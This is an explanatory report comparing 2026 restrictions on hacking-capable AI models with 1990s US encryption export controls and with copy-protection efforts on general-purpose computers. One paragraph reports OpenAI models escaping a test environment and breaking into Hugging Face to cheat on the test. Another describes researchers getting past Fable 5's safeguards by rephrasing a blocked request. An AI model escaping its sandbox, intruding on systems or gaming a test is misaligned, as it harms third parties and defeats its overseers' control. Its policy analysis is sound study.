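# Controls on AI that can hack, and their conflict with strong encryption and general-purpose computing

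## What is the dispute about?

In 2026 some artificial intelligence (AI) models became able to find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Governments and AI companies responded by restricting who may use such models. The restrictions revived an argument from the 1990s, when the United States treated encryption software as a weapon and limited its export. Critics think controls on AI repeat that mistake. They say the controls take tools away from people who defend computers, and that nobody can enforce the controls without inspecting private machines and messages. Supporters answer that only a few companies build the most capable AI, in enormous data centres, so a government can control it without interfering with laptops or private messages.

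An AI model that helps a software maker find bugs can also help an attacker find them. Anyone can read the source code of the web browser Firefox. In 2026 its maker, Mozilla, got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, and fixed 271 bugs found by the model in a single release. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, cites this figure in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* as a reason to keep such models available. But a criminal or a spy agency with the same model could have searched the same public code, got much the same list, and used it to look for ways to attack Firefox. Engineers call a flaw that weakens security a vulnerability, and a working method of using it an exploit. Most bugs found by these searches are far from being exploits, as Krikorian points out, but the models can often help develop exploits too.

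Nor does the wording of a request settle who is asking. In June 2026 researchers gave a later Anthropic model, Fable 5, some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. The model's safeguards blocked a direct request for a security review but let through a request for repairs, and the researchers then worked the output by hand into scripts that test whether a repair holds. A script like that has to trigger the flaw, or try to. On a repaired machine it confirms the fix, and on an unrepaired one it shows the way in. Katie Moussouris, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, calls this loop of finding, fixing and testing "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". Moussouris runs a security company and read the research before the public had heard of it. The US government took a darker view of the same findings and put Fable 5 and its sister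 model Mythos 5 under export control, a legal requirement to get a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners. (US law can count the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export too, a "deemed export".)

Technology with both harmful and legitimate uses is called "dual use". AI that can find and exploit flaws or break into networks is a hard case. This report calls such AI "offensive" for short, although defenders use the same abilities.

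### Three principles that engineers count as protections

Three principles are at stake: people should be free to encrypt their data without giving anyone else a way to read it, to run any program on computers they own, and to build and communicate on the internet without asking permission.

Strong encryption scrambles data so that nobody without the key can read it in any practical amount of time. The most widely used cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has keys of at least 128 bits, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company that carries the message cannot read it.

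Police and intelligence agencies have often asked for exceptional access, a built-in way to read encrypted data, meant for the authorities alone. Most security engineers object that nobody knows how to build such access so that only the right people can use it. The two bodies that oversaw the internet's technical standards, the IAB and IESG (1996), warned that leaving copies of keys with a third party creates "new points of vulnerability that can and will be attacked". A newer proposal, client-side scanning, leaves the encryption unchanged and checks content on the user's own device before it is encrypted.

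The strength of encryption rests on a secret key, and the cipher itself can be public. Cryptographers have held this view since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Replacing a leaked key is much faster than replacing a leaked cipher built into millions of devices. Public ciphers can also be tested by more people, which matters because nobody has proved that a practical cipher such as AES is unbreakable. The best evidence for its security is that many skilled people have studied its design and failed to break it.

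The US standards agency, NIST, chose AES that way. NIST's *AES Development* recounts that the agency asked in 1997 for ciphers that their designers would publish and let anyone use free of charge. Cryptographers around the world submitted fifteen, then spent two rounds attacking one another's designs in public before NIST picked a winner in 2000. NIST (2016) records that the National Security Agency approved a set of NIST's published algorithms, including AES, for protecting information up to Top Secret.

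Cryptographers test ciphers by publishing them, and programmers test ordinary code the same way, with weaker results. US government guidance from July 2026, reported by CyberScoop, rates open-source software as no more or less risky than other software; its advantage is that users can check it themselves instead of trusting the vendor. But people may not check it well enough. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find flaws including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for its security. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, the former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer describes talking to one of the original developers of some of the affected software and hearing "just silence on the other end".

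The second principle is that computers should remain general-purpose, able to run any program their owners give them within the limits of speed and memory. The best-known defence of this principle is *The Coming War on General Computation*, by the writer Cory Doctorow (2011). For security, owners need to be able to "examine and terminate" the processes running on their devices, as Doctorow puts it in a passage quoted by the German blogger Markus Beckedahl. Otherwise they cannot remove spyware. To enforce someone else's ban on certain programs, a computer needs a component that its owner can neither inspect nor switch off, and an attacker who takes control of that component gains the same protection from the owner.

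The third principle is that people may build and communicate on the internet without asking anyone first. *Permissionless innovation* (2013), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, presents this as a core goal alongside interoperability. It notes that Facebook needed no permit and no new network to start. That argument is mainly about growth. The 1996 statement connects the principle to security by objecting to rules that would allow cryptography "only to specially authorized organizations". If people need a licence to protect themselves, those the licensing office does not know about or does not like go unprotected.

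### Hosted models and open weights

Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to find thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's own developers did not know about, in every major operating system and web browser as well as other programs. The model found nearly all of them without human steering, and developed many of the exploits. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it first to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. This approach, called staged access, is meant to shorten the patch gap, which is the time between when attackers can use a flaw and when the affected systems are fixed. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* similarly refers to "a limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more common.

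Staged access works only while the provider keeps hold of the model. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, where users send it text and get text back. The provider can refuse a request, log it, ask for identification or close an account. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the developer has none of those powers over those copies. Opponents of open weights fear that safeguards, as Just Security puts it, "evaporate once the weights are public". Supporters concede much of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many companies, admits that altered versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse".

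Both sides often cite an incident from July 2026. During a security test, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading hosted models, but their safeguards interfered because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. Tom Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sensitive data leaving the company. Open weights helped the defender in this case. But the attackers were also AI models, with their safeguards off for the test, and Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of similar hacking soon.

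### Where a control can act

A government or a company can step in at four places: the chips, the training, the release of the weights, and access to the hosted model.

Chips are the earliest point at which controls can apply. Training a leading model takes a vast amount of computing power, or "compute", supplied by thousands of specialised processors. One well-known chip, the H100, costs about $40,000. Regulators can require chip factories and their customers to register, accept inspections and report resales. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a scheme of this sort called Plan A, a US–Chinese agreement proposed by the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Under Plan A, the chips would eventually carry software that lets either country halt their work. According to the post, US rules from January 2026 already make chipmakers identify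 their customers much as banks do, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China.

A control on training applies to the developer and might require a licence, safety tests or, in Plan A, a public record of how large each training run is. A control on release forbids publishing a model's weights, or training a model meant for publication. Plan A would have both countries stop new open-weight models after 2030. Timing matters most for release controls, because the developer may hold the only copy of the weights before release, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

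Access to a hosted model is the easiest thing to restrict, because the provider can do it in an evening. The June 2026 order targeted this kind of access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments that want to assess a model before anyone else, independent evaluators who test its safety, and defenders who need it for their work. A rule can easily admit one of these groups while excluding another.

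None of the four controls applies to a copy of the weights already on somebody's hard disk. A rule against keeping or running that copy would be a different kind of control, and much of the fear of surveillance is about such a rule.

### The critics' four arguments

People who oppose the restrictions tend to run several arguments together. They have different premises, and each can fail without the others.

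*Restrictions disarm defenders.* This argument assumes that nobody can remove the dangerous ability without losing the useful one, which is Moussouris's point about repairs and tests. It also assumes that attackers will get something comparable elsewhere, from foreign or open-weight models, while law-abiding defenders go without. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the June order had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Supporters of controls reply that a delay hurts attackers too, and that software maintainers who get a model first may end up safer than if everyone got it at once.

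*Controls on software that anyone can copy need surveillance or locked computers.* Jeremy Howard (2023) gives the fullest version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argues that models are general-purpose devices, so no developer can guarantee that they will do no harm. Weights are just numbers, which people can steal and share for free. Owners of ordinary gaming computers could also train models together over the internet, so a limit on compute would have to extend to home machines. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who wrote that exhaustive enforcement would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers" and called that unacceptable. The usual reply is that enforcement doesn't have to be exhaustive, because controls on chip factories, data centres and large developers can achieve most of their purpose.

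Critics argue that earlier controls failed and did damage, and that AI resembles the things governments tried to control before. Engineers wrote in 1996 that "any hobbyist can program a PC to do powerful encryption", so export rules held back honest companies and stopped nobody else. Moussouris cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of countries coordinate their export controls. In 2013 it added controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered people reporting security flaws and responding to attacks. An article in Lawfare cites the chip controls on China, after which Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on one large platform to a majority, though their low price also contributed. Supporters of controls answer that no hobbyist can train a leading AI model at home, so the encryption precedent may not apply to AI.

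*Code is speech.* The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, fought the encryption rules in court in the 1990s and helped establish that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects software as a way of expressing ideas. It argues that limits on AI models raise the same concerns, though it concedes that the models "raise new questions". The argument depends on a model being like the source code in those cases. The obvious objection is that people write source code for other people to read, but nobody reads a model's weights, and a company that offers a hosted model doesn't publish any code.

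People most often confuse the argument that restrictions hurt defenders with the argument that they require surveillance. The June order took effect without a search of anyone's laptop, because Anthropic switched the models off. If the order left defenders worse off, then restrictions can hurt defenders without any surveillance. A ban on possessing open weights that people have already downloaded might, on balance, hurt attackers more than defenders and still require searches of private computers to enforce. The constitutional argument is separate from both, because whether a policy is lawful doesn't depend on whether it is wise.

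### Who is on which side

Civil-liberties groups such as EFF distrust the government's power to impose these controls, and think the June order could let an administration punish a company it dislikes. EFF does accept that the risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations", as long as these are rational and evenhanded.

Security practitioners mostly want to keep their tools. Stamos organised a letter against the order, and nearly 150 of them signed it. The early signers included people from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Practitioners also object to restrictions that companies can impose without any law. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" in the models themselves.

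Open-model advocates want weights to stay downloadable, for the sake of competition and customers' independence as well as security. AI companies are divided, and some of their positions are unclear. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed the open-weights letter, and Anthropic is not among the signatories. Yet Uren cites an anonymous source close to the Trump administration who says that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months.

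National-security officials fear what a capable model could do in hostile hands. The Lawfare article, though sceptical of export controls, presents their concern that if the safeguards failed, such a model could give an enemy "real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems". Commercial rivalry with China is also a factor, and US officials have threatened sanctions against Chinese developers for training their models on the outputs of American ones. AI safety researchers often back controls for reasons well beyond hacking. Plan A cites the risks of losing control of AI, or of one company or government using it to take power.

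These camps only partly match those in the older dispute over encryption. Some people defend strong encryption and also want controls on AI, which is consistent because inspecting a chip factory does not let anyone decrypt private messages. Plan A combines chip inspections with a requirement that consumer AI services keep no record of users' conversations, a stronger privacy rule than most of them follow today. Krikorian favours open models and claims to have backed every serious attempt at reviewable oversight of AI. He objected to the June order because the government published no threshold, gave no technical finding and left no way to contest the decision.

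## What happened when the United States restricted the export of encryption?

For about 25 years, the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption. It pressured university researchers in the late 1970s, required licences for exports through the 1980s and 1990s, and gave up most of the restrictions in January 2000. The results were mixed, though opponents of AI controls usually describe the effort as a plain failure. The rules probably did slow the everyday use of encryption for some years, but they could not keep encryption from major foreign powers, and they left weaknesses in web security that researchers were still finding in 2016.

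### From pressure on researchers to the 40-bit limit

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had cryptography largely to itself. Then academics began to publish research on it. Their biggest advance was public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a tapped line. When Martin Hellman and other Stanford researchers planned to present related work at a conference, an NSA employee unofficially warned the engineering society IEEE that the talk could break export law, because foreigners might hear it. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway.

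*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study by a committee of outside experts, records other attempts from those years. The NSA imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, but the order did not last. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA public-key cipher, applied for a grant from the National Science Foundation. The NSA offered to take over the funding of all unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund it. Under the voluntary arrangement eventually reached, researchers sent papers to the NSA before publication. By 1996 the agency had asked for only a few changes, and the committee saw no lasting chilling effect on academic work.

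Companies had a harder time. The State Department kept encryption on the Munitions List of military goods, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence. Officials then gradually loosened the rules. Products that only checked passwords or detected tampering moved to the Commerce Department's milder list, and banks could get encryption of any strength for moving money. In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association agreed on terms for mass-market software. This software could be exported easily if it used one of two named ciphers with a 40-bit key, and if any public key used to set up the connection had at most 512 bits. (Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones for the same security.) The National Research Council looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and attributed the limit to political compromise.

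The export rules were written for military hardware and fitted software badly. In 1994 officials ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported freely, but that a diskette containing the same programs needed a licence. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption if they had an interface that let customers add it.

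The most famous investigation was of Phil Zimmermann, the American programmer who wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting e-mail with keys far longer than the export limit. PGP was released on the internet in 1991 and spread abroad almost immediately. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether Zimmermann had exported munitions without a licence, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then, people all over the world had copies, and MIT Press had published the source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later produced a working copy of a newer version by scanning printed code that had been legally exported on paper.

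### What the government stood to lose

Most officials who defended these rules knew that strong encryption would eventually spread. According to the National Research Council, the controls were meant to delay that spread and to let the government watch and influence what American companies were building. A company that wanted an export licence had to show the NSA how its product worked, often including the source code. The NSA would lose this information if foreign companies took over the market.

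Delay mattered because much of the traffic that the United States intercepted abroad was still unencrypted. A foreign ministry that wanted a good cipher could build one. The intelligence agencies worried more about strong encryption built into popular e-mail programs and browsers, because people would use it without deciding to. Stand-alone programs from the internet worried them less, because these were awkward and few people used them.

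The police had similar worries about criminals. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" sales of encryption inside the United States too. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members held security clearances and saw the classified material. The National Research Council accepted that encryption would significantly impair some criminal investigations and that looser rules would reduce the intelligence the country could gather, at least in the short term. It also concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without the classified material.

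### How long a short key lasts

A key of n bits is a string of n zeros and ones, so there are 2^n possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Suppose an attacker can test a billion keys a second:

- A 40-bit key has about 1.1 × 10^12 possible values. Testing them all takes about 1,100 seconds, or 18 minutes.
- A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10^16. The search is 2^16, or 65,536, times longer, about 2.3 years.
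- A 128-bit key, the shortest that AES uses, would take about 10^22 years.

An attacker who tries the possible keys one by one finds the right one, on average, after trying half of them. Exporters could therefore sell a product that an ordinary snoop could break with some effort and a well-equipped agency could break with very little.

In 1995 no hobbyist could test a billion keys a second, but breaking a 40-bit key did not require that speed. Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used borrowed machines to decrypt a recorded order to Netscape's online shop in eight days. The order had an invented name and address and was sent in the browser's "secure" mode. A few months later a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same with a single computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. Public contests with cash prizes followed in 1997 and soon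 moved on to the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's own standard for unclassified data.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Thousands of volunteers' computers, linked over the internet | About 3 months |
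| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |

EFF built the 1998 machine to show that DES was obsolete. It tested roughly 90 billion keys a second and could have tried every possible DES key in about nine days.

IBM's original design for DES used 128-bit keys, but the final standard, on which the NSA advised, used 56-bit keys. Many people suspected sabotage. The key certainly became weaker, but the National Research Council notes that other changes the NSA suggested seem to have strengthened the cipher against a method of attack that few outsiders knew about at the time.

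Americans ended up with short keys as well, although no law limited what they could use at home. Netscape sold a boxed browser with keys of up to 128 bits but limited its free download to 40 bits because foreigners could fetch it. Most Americans took the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace if they knew they could and made the effort. American software companies earned about half their revenue abroad, and a second version of a product cost money to make, sell and support, so many sold everyone the version that would pass export review.

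The rules sometimes harmed American companies overseas, too. One multinational told the committee about a break-in at its support offices in China, where the intruders apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had hindered this because a Chinese company owned the site.

### Why the rules ended

In 1996 the National Research Council recommended that the government gradually relax the export controls but not abolish them. It said that products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, and that companies should quickly get approval to receive stronger products if they agreed to hand over decrypted data on a lawful request. It argued that keeping some controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. The council also opposed any law against making, selling or using encryption inside the United States.

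The Clinton administration was unenthusiastic about even the 56-bit proposal. American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption* reported that Vice President Al Gore made looser rules conditional on "key escrow", in which a third party keeps copies of users' keys. The government had already tried this with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones. At the end of 1996, the government moved most encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department rules. According to the Federal Register's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build systems that let the authorities recover keys.

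That condition lasted two years. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) dates the next change to 31 December 1998, when 56-bit products became exportable to almost anyone and banks, health bodies and online merchants in many countries could buy 128-bit ones. Five months earlier, in July, EFF had shown that DES, a 56-bit cipher, was unsafe by breaking it in 56 hours. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would drop the limit on key length, with some exceptions, and no longer ask for key recovery. It published the new rules in January 2000.

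People give four reasons for the retreat, and some are better than others. One is that foreign companies were already selling encryption that American companies could not export. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. But the National Research Council read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products and found elementary mistakes. One manual suggested "billbum" as a key for a user called Bill. American products were not obviously better: an amateur reviewer got into files protected by four of eight popular programs in under two hours. A government study in January 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Foreign competition in 1996 was therefore mainly a future threat, but a believable one, because a single country with loose rules would be enough to produce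 a rival.

Lost sales are also hard to measure. Estimates of the affected market ran from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and the committee could not narrow the range to within a factor of 100. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how industry and privacy groups lobbied Congress to loosen the rules, and five House committees took up a bill to do so despite the administration's opposition. The administration also wanted American companies to dominate online shopping, which needed encryption that customers abroad would trust.

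Lawsuits added to the pressure on the administration but did not settle whether the rules violated free speech. Judges disagreed, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* attributes the split to whether a court saw encryption software as expression or as a working tool. The committee's report gave critics a respectable middle position, but the administration took more than two years to reach even the report's 56-bit recommendation, then went well past it within another year. That timing suggests that pressure from business and Congress mattered more than the report or the lawsuits. The key-breaking contests probably helped by making each compromise on key length look foolish soon after it was proposed.

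### The weak modes that outlived the rules

When a browser opens a secure connection, it first agrees with the server on which ciphers to use, through a protocol called SSL or its successor, TLS. The relevant versions, listed in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), date from 1995 to 1999, when the export limits were in force. Their designers included deliberately weak "export" modes so that browsers sold abroad could connect. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these modes, but a lot of server software still accepted them, and in 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks that used them against people with modern browsers.

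*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes the first attack, FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, intercepts the browser's opening message and changes it into a request for export-grade RSA. The server answers with a 512-bit key. A browser should refuse a weak key that it did not ask for, but bugs in Safari, Internet Explorer and several other browsers made them accept it. The attacker then has to factor the key, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to produce it. That took about 12 hours in 2015, according to slides from the French security association OSSIR (2015), which is too long to do while a page loads. But servers often reused the same weak key to save computation, so an attacker could break it once and then intercept later visitors' connections.

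Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet when the flaw became public on 3 March. They found that 36.7 percent of web servers with certificates trusted by browsers accepted the weak mode, as did 9.6 percent of the million most popular sites. About a week later, the first figure had fallen to 6.5 percent and the second to 8.5 percent. The first fell so fast because most of the exposed servers seem to have belonged to a few big companies, such as Akamai, that deliver web pages for others. The exposed sites included those of the White House, the FBI's tip line and the NSA, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green.

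Logjam attacks a different way of agreeing on a key, Diffie-Hellman, in which each side combines its own secret number with a large prime number that both know. The export mode limited the prime to 512 bits. Here the fault was in TLS itself. The server signs its message containing the prime, but the signature does not cover the choice of mode, so an attacker can pass off an export-grade prime as a normal one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), an updated version of a 2015 paper, found that the attack worked on 8.4 percent of the million most popular sites. For servers with trusted certificates, it gives 3.4 percent in one place and 4.9 percent in another. Of the exposed popular sites, 92 percent used one of two primes. After a week of computation on each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

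*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that works even when the browser uses only strong encryption. Many organisations used the same RSA key on several machines. If one of them, perhaps a forgotten mail server, still accepted the 1995 version of SSL with its 40-bit export ciphers, an attacker could use it to decrypt traffic recorded from the others. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections, sends about 40,000 specially crafted messages to the old machine, and breaks the 40-bit keys in the replies. Each reply reveals a little about one of the recorded connections, until the attacker can read it. The computing cost $440 on rented machines and took less than eight hours. A third of all web servers were vulnerable, as were 22 percent of those with trusted certificates and 25 percent of the million most popular sites.

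By then a 40-bit key offered almost no protection. A $400 graphics card in the DROWN experiments tested 515 million keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in 36 minutes. Per dollar of hardware, it was about 130,000 times as fast as the MIT student's computer in 1996, enough to offset about 17 extra bits of key length. The comparison is rough because the ciphers differ, but a 56-bit key in 2016 cost about as much to break as a 40-bit key had when the limit was in force.

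These percentages count servers that an attacker could have exploited, and nobody knows how many real attacks there were. Each attack relied on a weakness that designers had added to satisfy the export rules, but the rules were not the only cause. FREAK needed buggy browsers, DROWN needed an obsolete protocol and shared keys, and software makers had had fifteen years to delete the old modes. Some administrators thought they had switched off the export ciphers, but Aviram and colleagues discovered that a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let attackers select them anyway.

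### What counts as failure

The controls did not keep strong encryption from America's most capable adversaries, and could hardly have done so. The National Research Council reported that some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable for all practical purposes, and that major powers tended to make their own. Smaller companies and poorer governments were less able to do that and more likely to depend on commercial products, so the controls worked best against those with the least expertise.

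The controls probably delayed the spread of encryption somewhat. The same committee, which wanted looser rules, concluded that they had had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, the rules clearly held back their encryption products, and few foreign companies offered anything as convenient. But encryption was not widely used in the United States either, where people were free to buy it. The committee thought indifference to security was probably part of the explanation both there and abroad. It did not say how many years the controls had delayed encryption, and there is no market unaffected by them to use as a comparison.

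The government more easily achieved its aim of watching the industry. As long as companies needed licences, it learned in detail what they were making, and even after 2000 exporters had to submit many products for a technical review. This created uncertainty for companies, and several told the committee in confidence that they were afraid to criticise the system openly in case it hurt their next application.

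The rules made ordinary users less secure, first through the 40-bit products that Americans used at home and later through the export modes that FREAK, Logjam and DROWN exploited. Nobody has quantified that harm to compare it with the intelligence gained, much of which is still secret. Any judgment of the whole policy therefore depends partly on how valuable one thinks the intercepted traffic was.

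Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argues in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024) that the government did not lose much when it gave in. Companies used the new freedom to protect payments, while most e-mail and messages stayed readable to the firms that carried them. Those firms built businesses on collecting personal data, and the authorities could go to them for it. In Whittaker's view the outcome was "to trade privacy for encryption". Whittaker suspects that officials expected this when they relaxed the rules, but admits to having no hard proof.

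## Can a general-purpose computer be stopped from running certain programs?

The export rules on encryption applied at the border. Once an American had a copy of PGP, no rule prohibited them from running it on their own computer. A ban on running a program is harder to enforce than an export rule, because computers are designed to run whatever program their owner supplies. Manufacturers can make machines that run only approved programs, and more than a billion people carry phones that work this way. But nobody knows how to make a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones.

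### Why no computer runs every program but one

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could do the work of any other computing machine. It reads a description of the other machine as data and carries out each step that machine would take. Every general-purpose computer can do this, within the limits of its speed and memory. People can play 1980s console games on their phones because a program called an emulator reproduces the old console's processor, instruction by instruction.

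Suppose a law bans a program for copying DVDs, and a manufacturer makes laptops that block it. The owner can rewrite the program so that it looks different, or run it inside an emulator, so that the laptop detects only the emulator, which is legal. Web browsers and spreadsheets can also carry out instructions that the user supplies. To block the program completely, the manufacturer would have to remove all these options, and the laptop would no longer be a general-purpose computer.

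No laptop can check what a program will do before running it and be right about every program. Henry Rice published a proof of this in 1953. Suppose a checker could correctly answer a question such as "will this program ever copy a DVD?" for every program. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker's answer is no, the program copies the disc, and if the answer is yes, it stops without copying. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

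Rice's theorem leaves room for imperfect checkers. A checker can be right about most programs, as antivirus software is, or it can reject every program it cannot clear, including many harmless ones. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could examine them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 states.

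An approved-programs list avoids the problem because the device doesn't have to check what a program does. The approver signs each accepted program with a secret key, and the device runs only programs with a valid signature. This can work well, but owners cannot run a program they have just written, and the approver has to watch for programs that run other programs, such as the game emulators that Apple kept out of its App Store until April 2024. Doctorow, in *Dead canary in the coalmine*, calls the general-purpose nature of computers "an iron law of nature". That is fair as mathematics, but a company can still sell a computer whose owner cannot use its generality.

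### From a banned program to a hidden supervisor

Doctorow argued in a 2011 talk that lawmakers who regulate cars sensibly do badly with computers because they assume any complicated product can lose a feature, as a car can lose its hands-free phone and still be a car. He thinks computers are more like wheels. Nobody would try to stop bank robbers by redesigning the wheel, because no wheel works only for honest drivers. When a customer or a law demands a computer that won't run some program, engineers supply what Doctorow calls "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". The added software watches what the owner runs and stops the forbidden program.

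The added software then needs protection from the computer's owner. Doctorow's example is a film sold as an encrypted file, with a player program that unlocks it under certain conditions. The player has to contain the key, so the seller must stop customers from looking for it. The seller must also stop them from saving the unlocked film. Some customers will succeed anyway, so the seller must then stop them from sharing the film, explaining their method or publishing the key. Enforcing a rule about copying therefore means restricting people from inspecting their own computers and telling others what they found. Doctorow expects each failure to lead to a stricter rule, and he expects industries with more serious grievances than Hollywood's to ask for the same kind of controls.

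*The Generative Internet* (2006), by the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, describes how customers' demand for security could lead to locked computers. Zittrain calls PCs "generative" because outsiders can easily invent new uses for them and share the results. The same openness lets viruses run, and he thought people would eventually pay to be rid of them. In his scenario, the operating system at first only warns about unknown programs, which helps little because most users cannot judge the warning. The manufacturer then offers to approve programs for them. Automatic updates also let it change or delete software on machines it has already sold. Governments eventually notice this power and ask to use it. Zittrain points out that Microsoft could easily have sent out an update that treated an illegal DVD program as a virus.

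Something similar had already happened to satellite television receivers. Just before the 2001 Super Bowl, DirecTV broadcast a signal that disabled hacked access cards, reportedly leaving the words "Game Over" in their memory.

Zittrain was more willing than Doctorow to accept some control. He wrote in the article that there is no basis for insisting that openness should always win, and he suggested PCs with a safe mode for trusted programs and an experimental mode for the rest.

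### Copy protection, from DVDs to the Sony rootkit

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal in the United States to break a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to distribute tools for doing so. One of the first big cases was about DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released it in 1999 after working on it with others online. DVDs used 40-bit keys, the same length that the export rules favoured. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, and the courts rejected its free-speech defence and ordered it to stop posting or linking to the program. By then copies had spread widely, and protesters had printed the code on T-shirts. The law worked better against companies. In 2009 a court stopped RealNetworks from selling a DVD copier in the United States, but free programs that did the same job stayed easy to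 find.

The law also affected researchers. In 2000 a music-industry group invited the public to try to remove the hidden marks it planned to put in recordings. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, succeeded and turned down the prize money, which would have required secrecy. When the team was about to present its paper in April 2001, the group warned that publication could lead to legal action under the 1998 law, and the researchers withdrew. They sued, the industry said it had never intended to sue them, and they presented the paper that August. The group's warning resembled the NSA employee's warning to the Stanford cryptographers in the 1970s, but this time the researchers did cancel a talk.

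In 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill that never became law but came closer to requiring Doctorow's locked computer than anything Congress has passed. It covered "any hardware or software" that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, which includes practically every computer. Manufacturers would have had to agree on a way to mark restricted files and then build products that enforced the restrictions. If they could not agree, the Federal Communications Commission would have chosen for them. Zittrain thought the sponsors meant the bill mainly as a warning, but he saw the logic in it, since a player that enforces restrictions achieves little if the customer can install another that doesn't.

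Sony BMG tried to do without such a law. In 2005 it sold millions of music CDs (six million, according to Doctorow) that installed copy-control software when someone played them on a Windows PC. The software hid itself with a rootkit, a program that makes the operating system misreport which files and processes are present. The rootkit concealed anything whose name began with a certain string, and within two weeks of its exposure, criminals were using that string to hide malware. Alex Halderman, a Princeton student, had already found security holes in Sony's copy-protection software but, according to EFF, held back the findings for several weeks to consult lawyers about the 1998 law.

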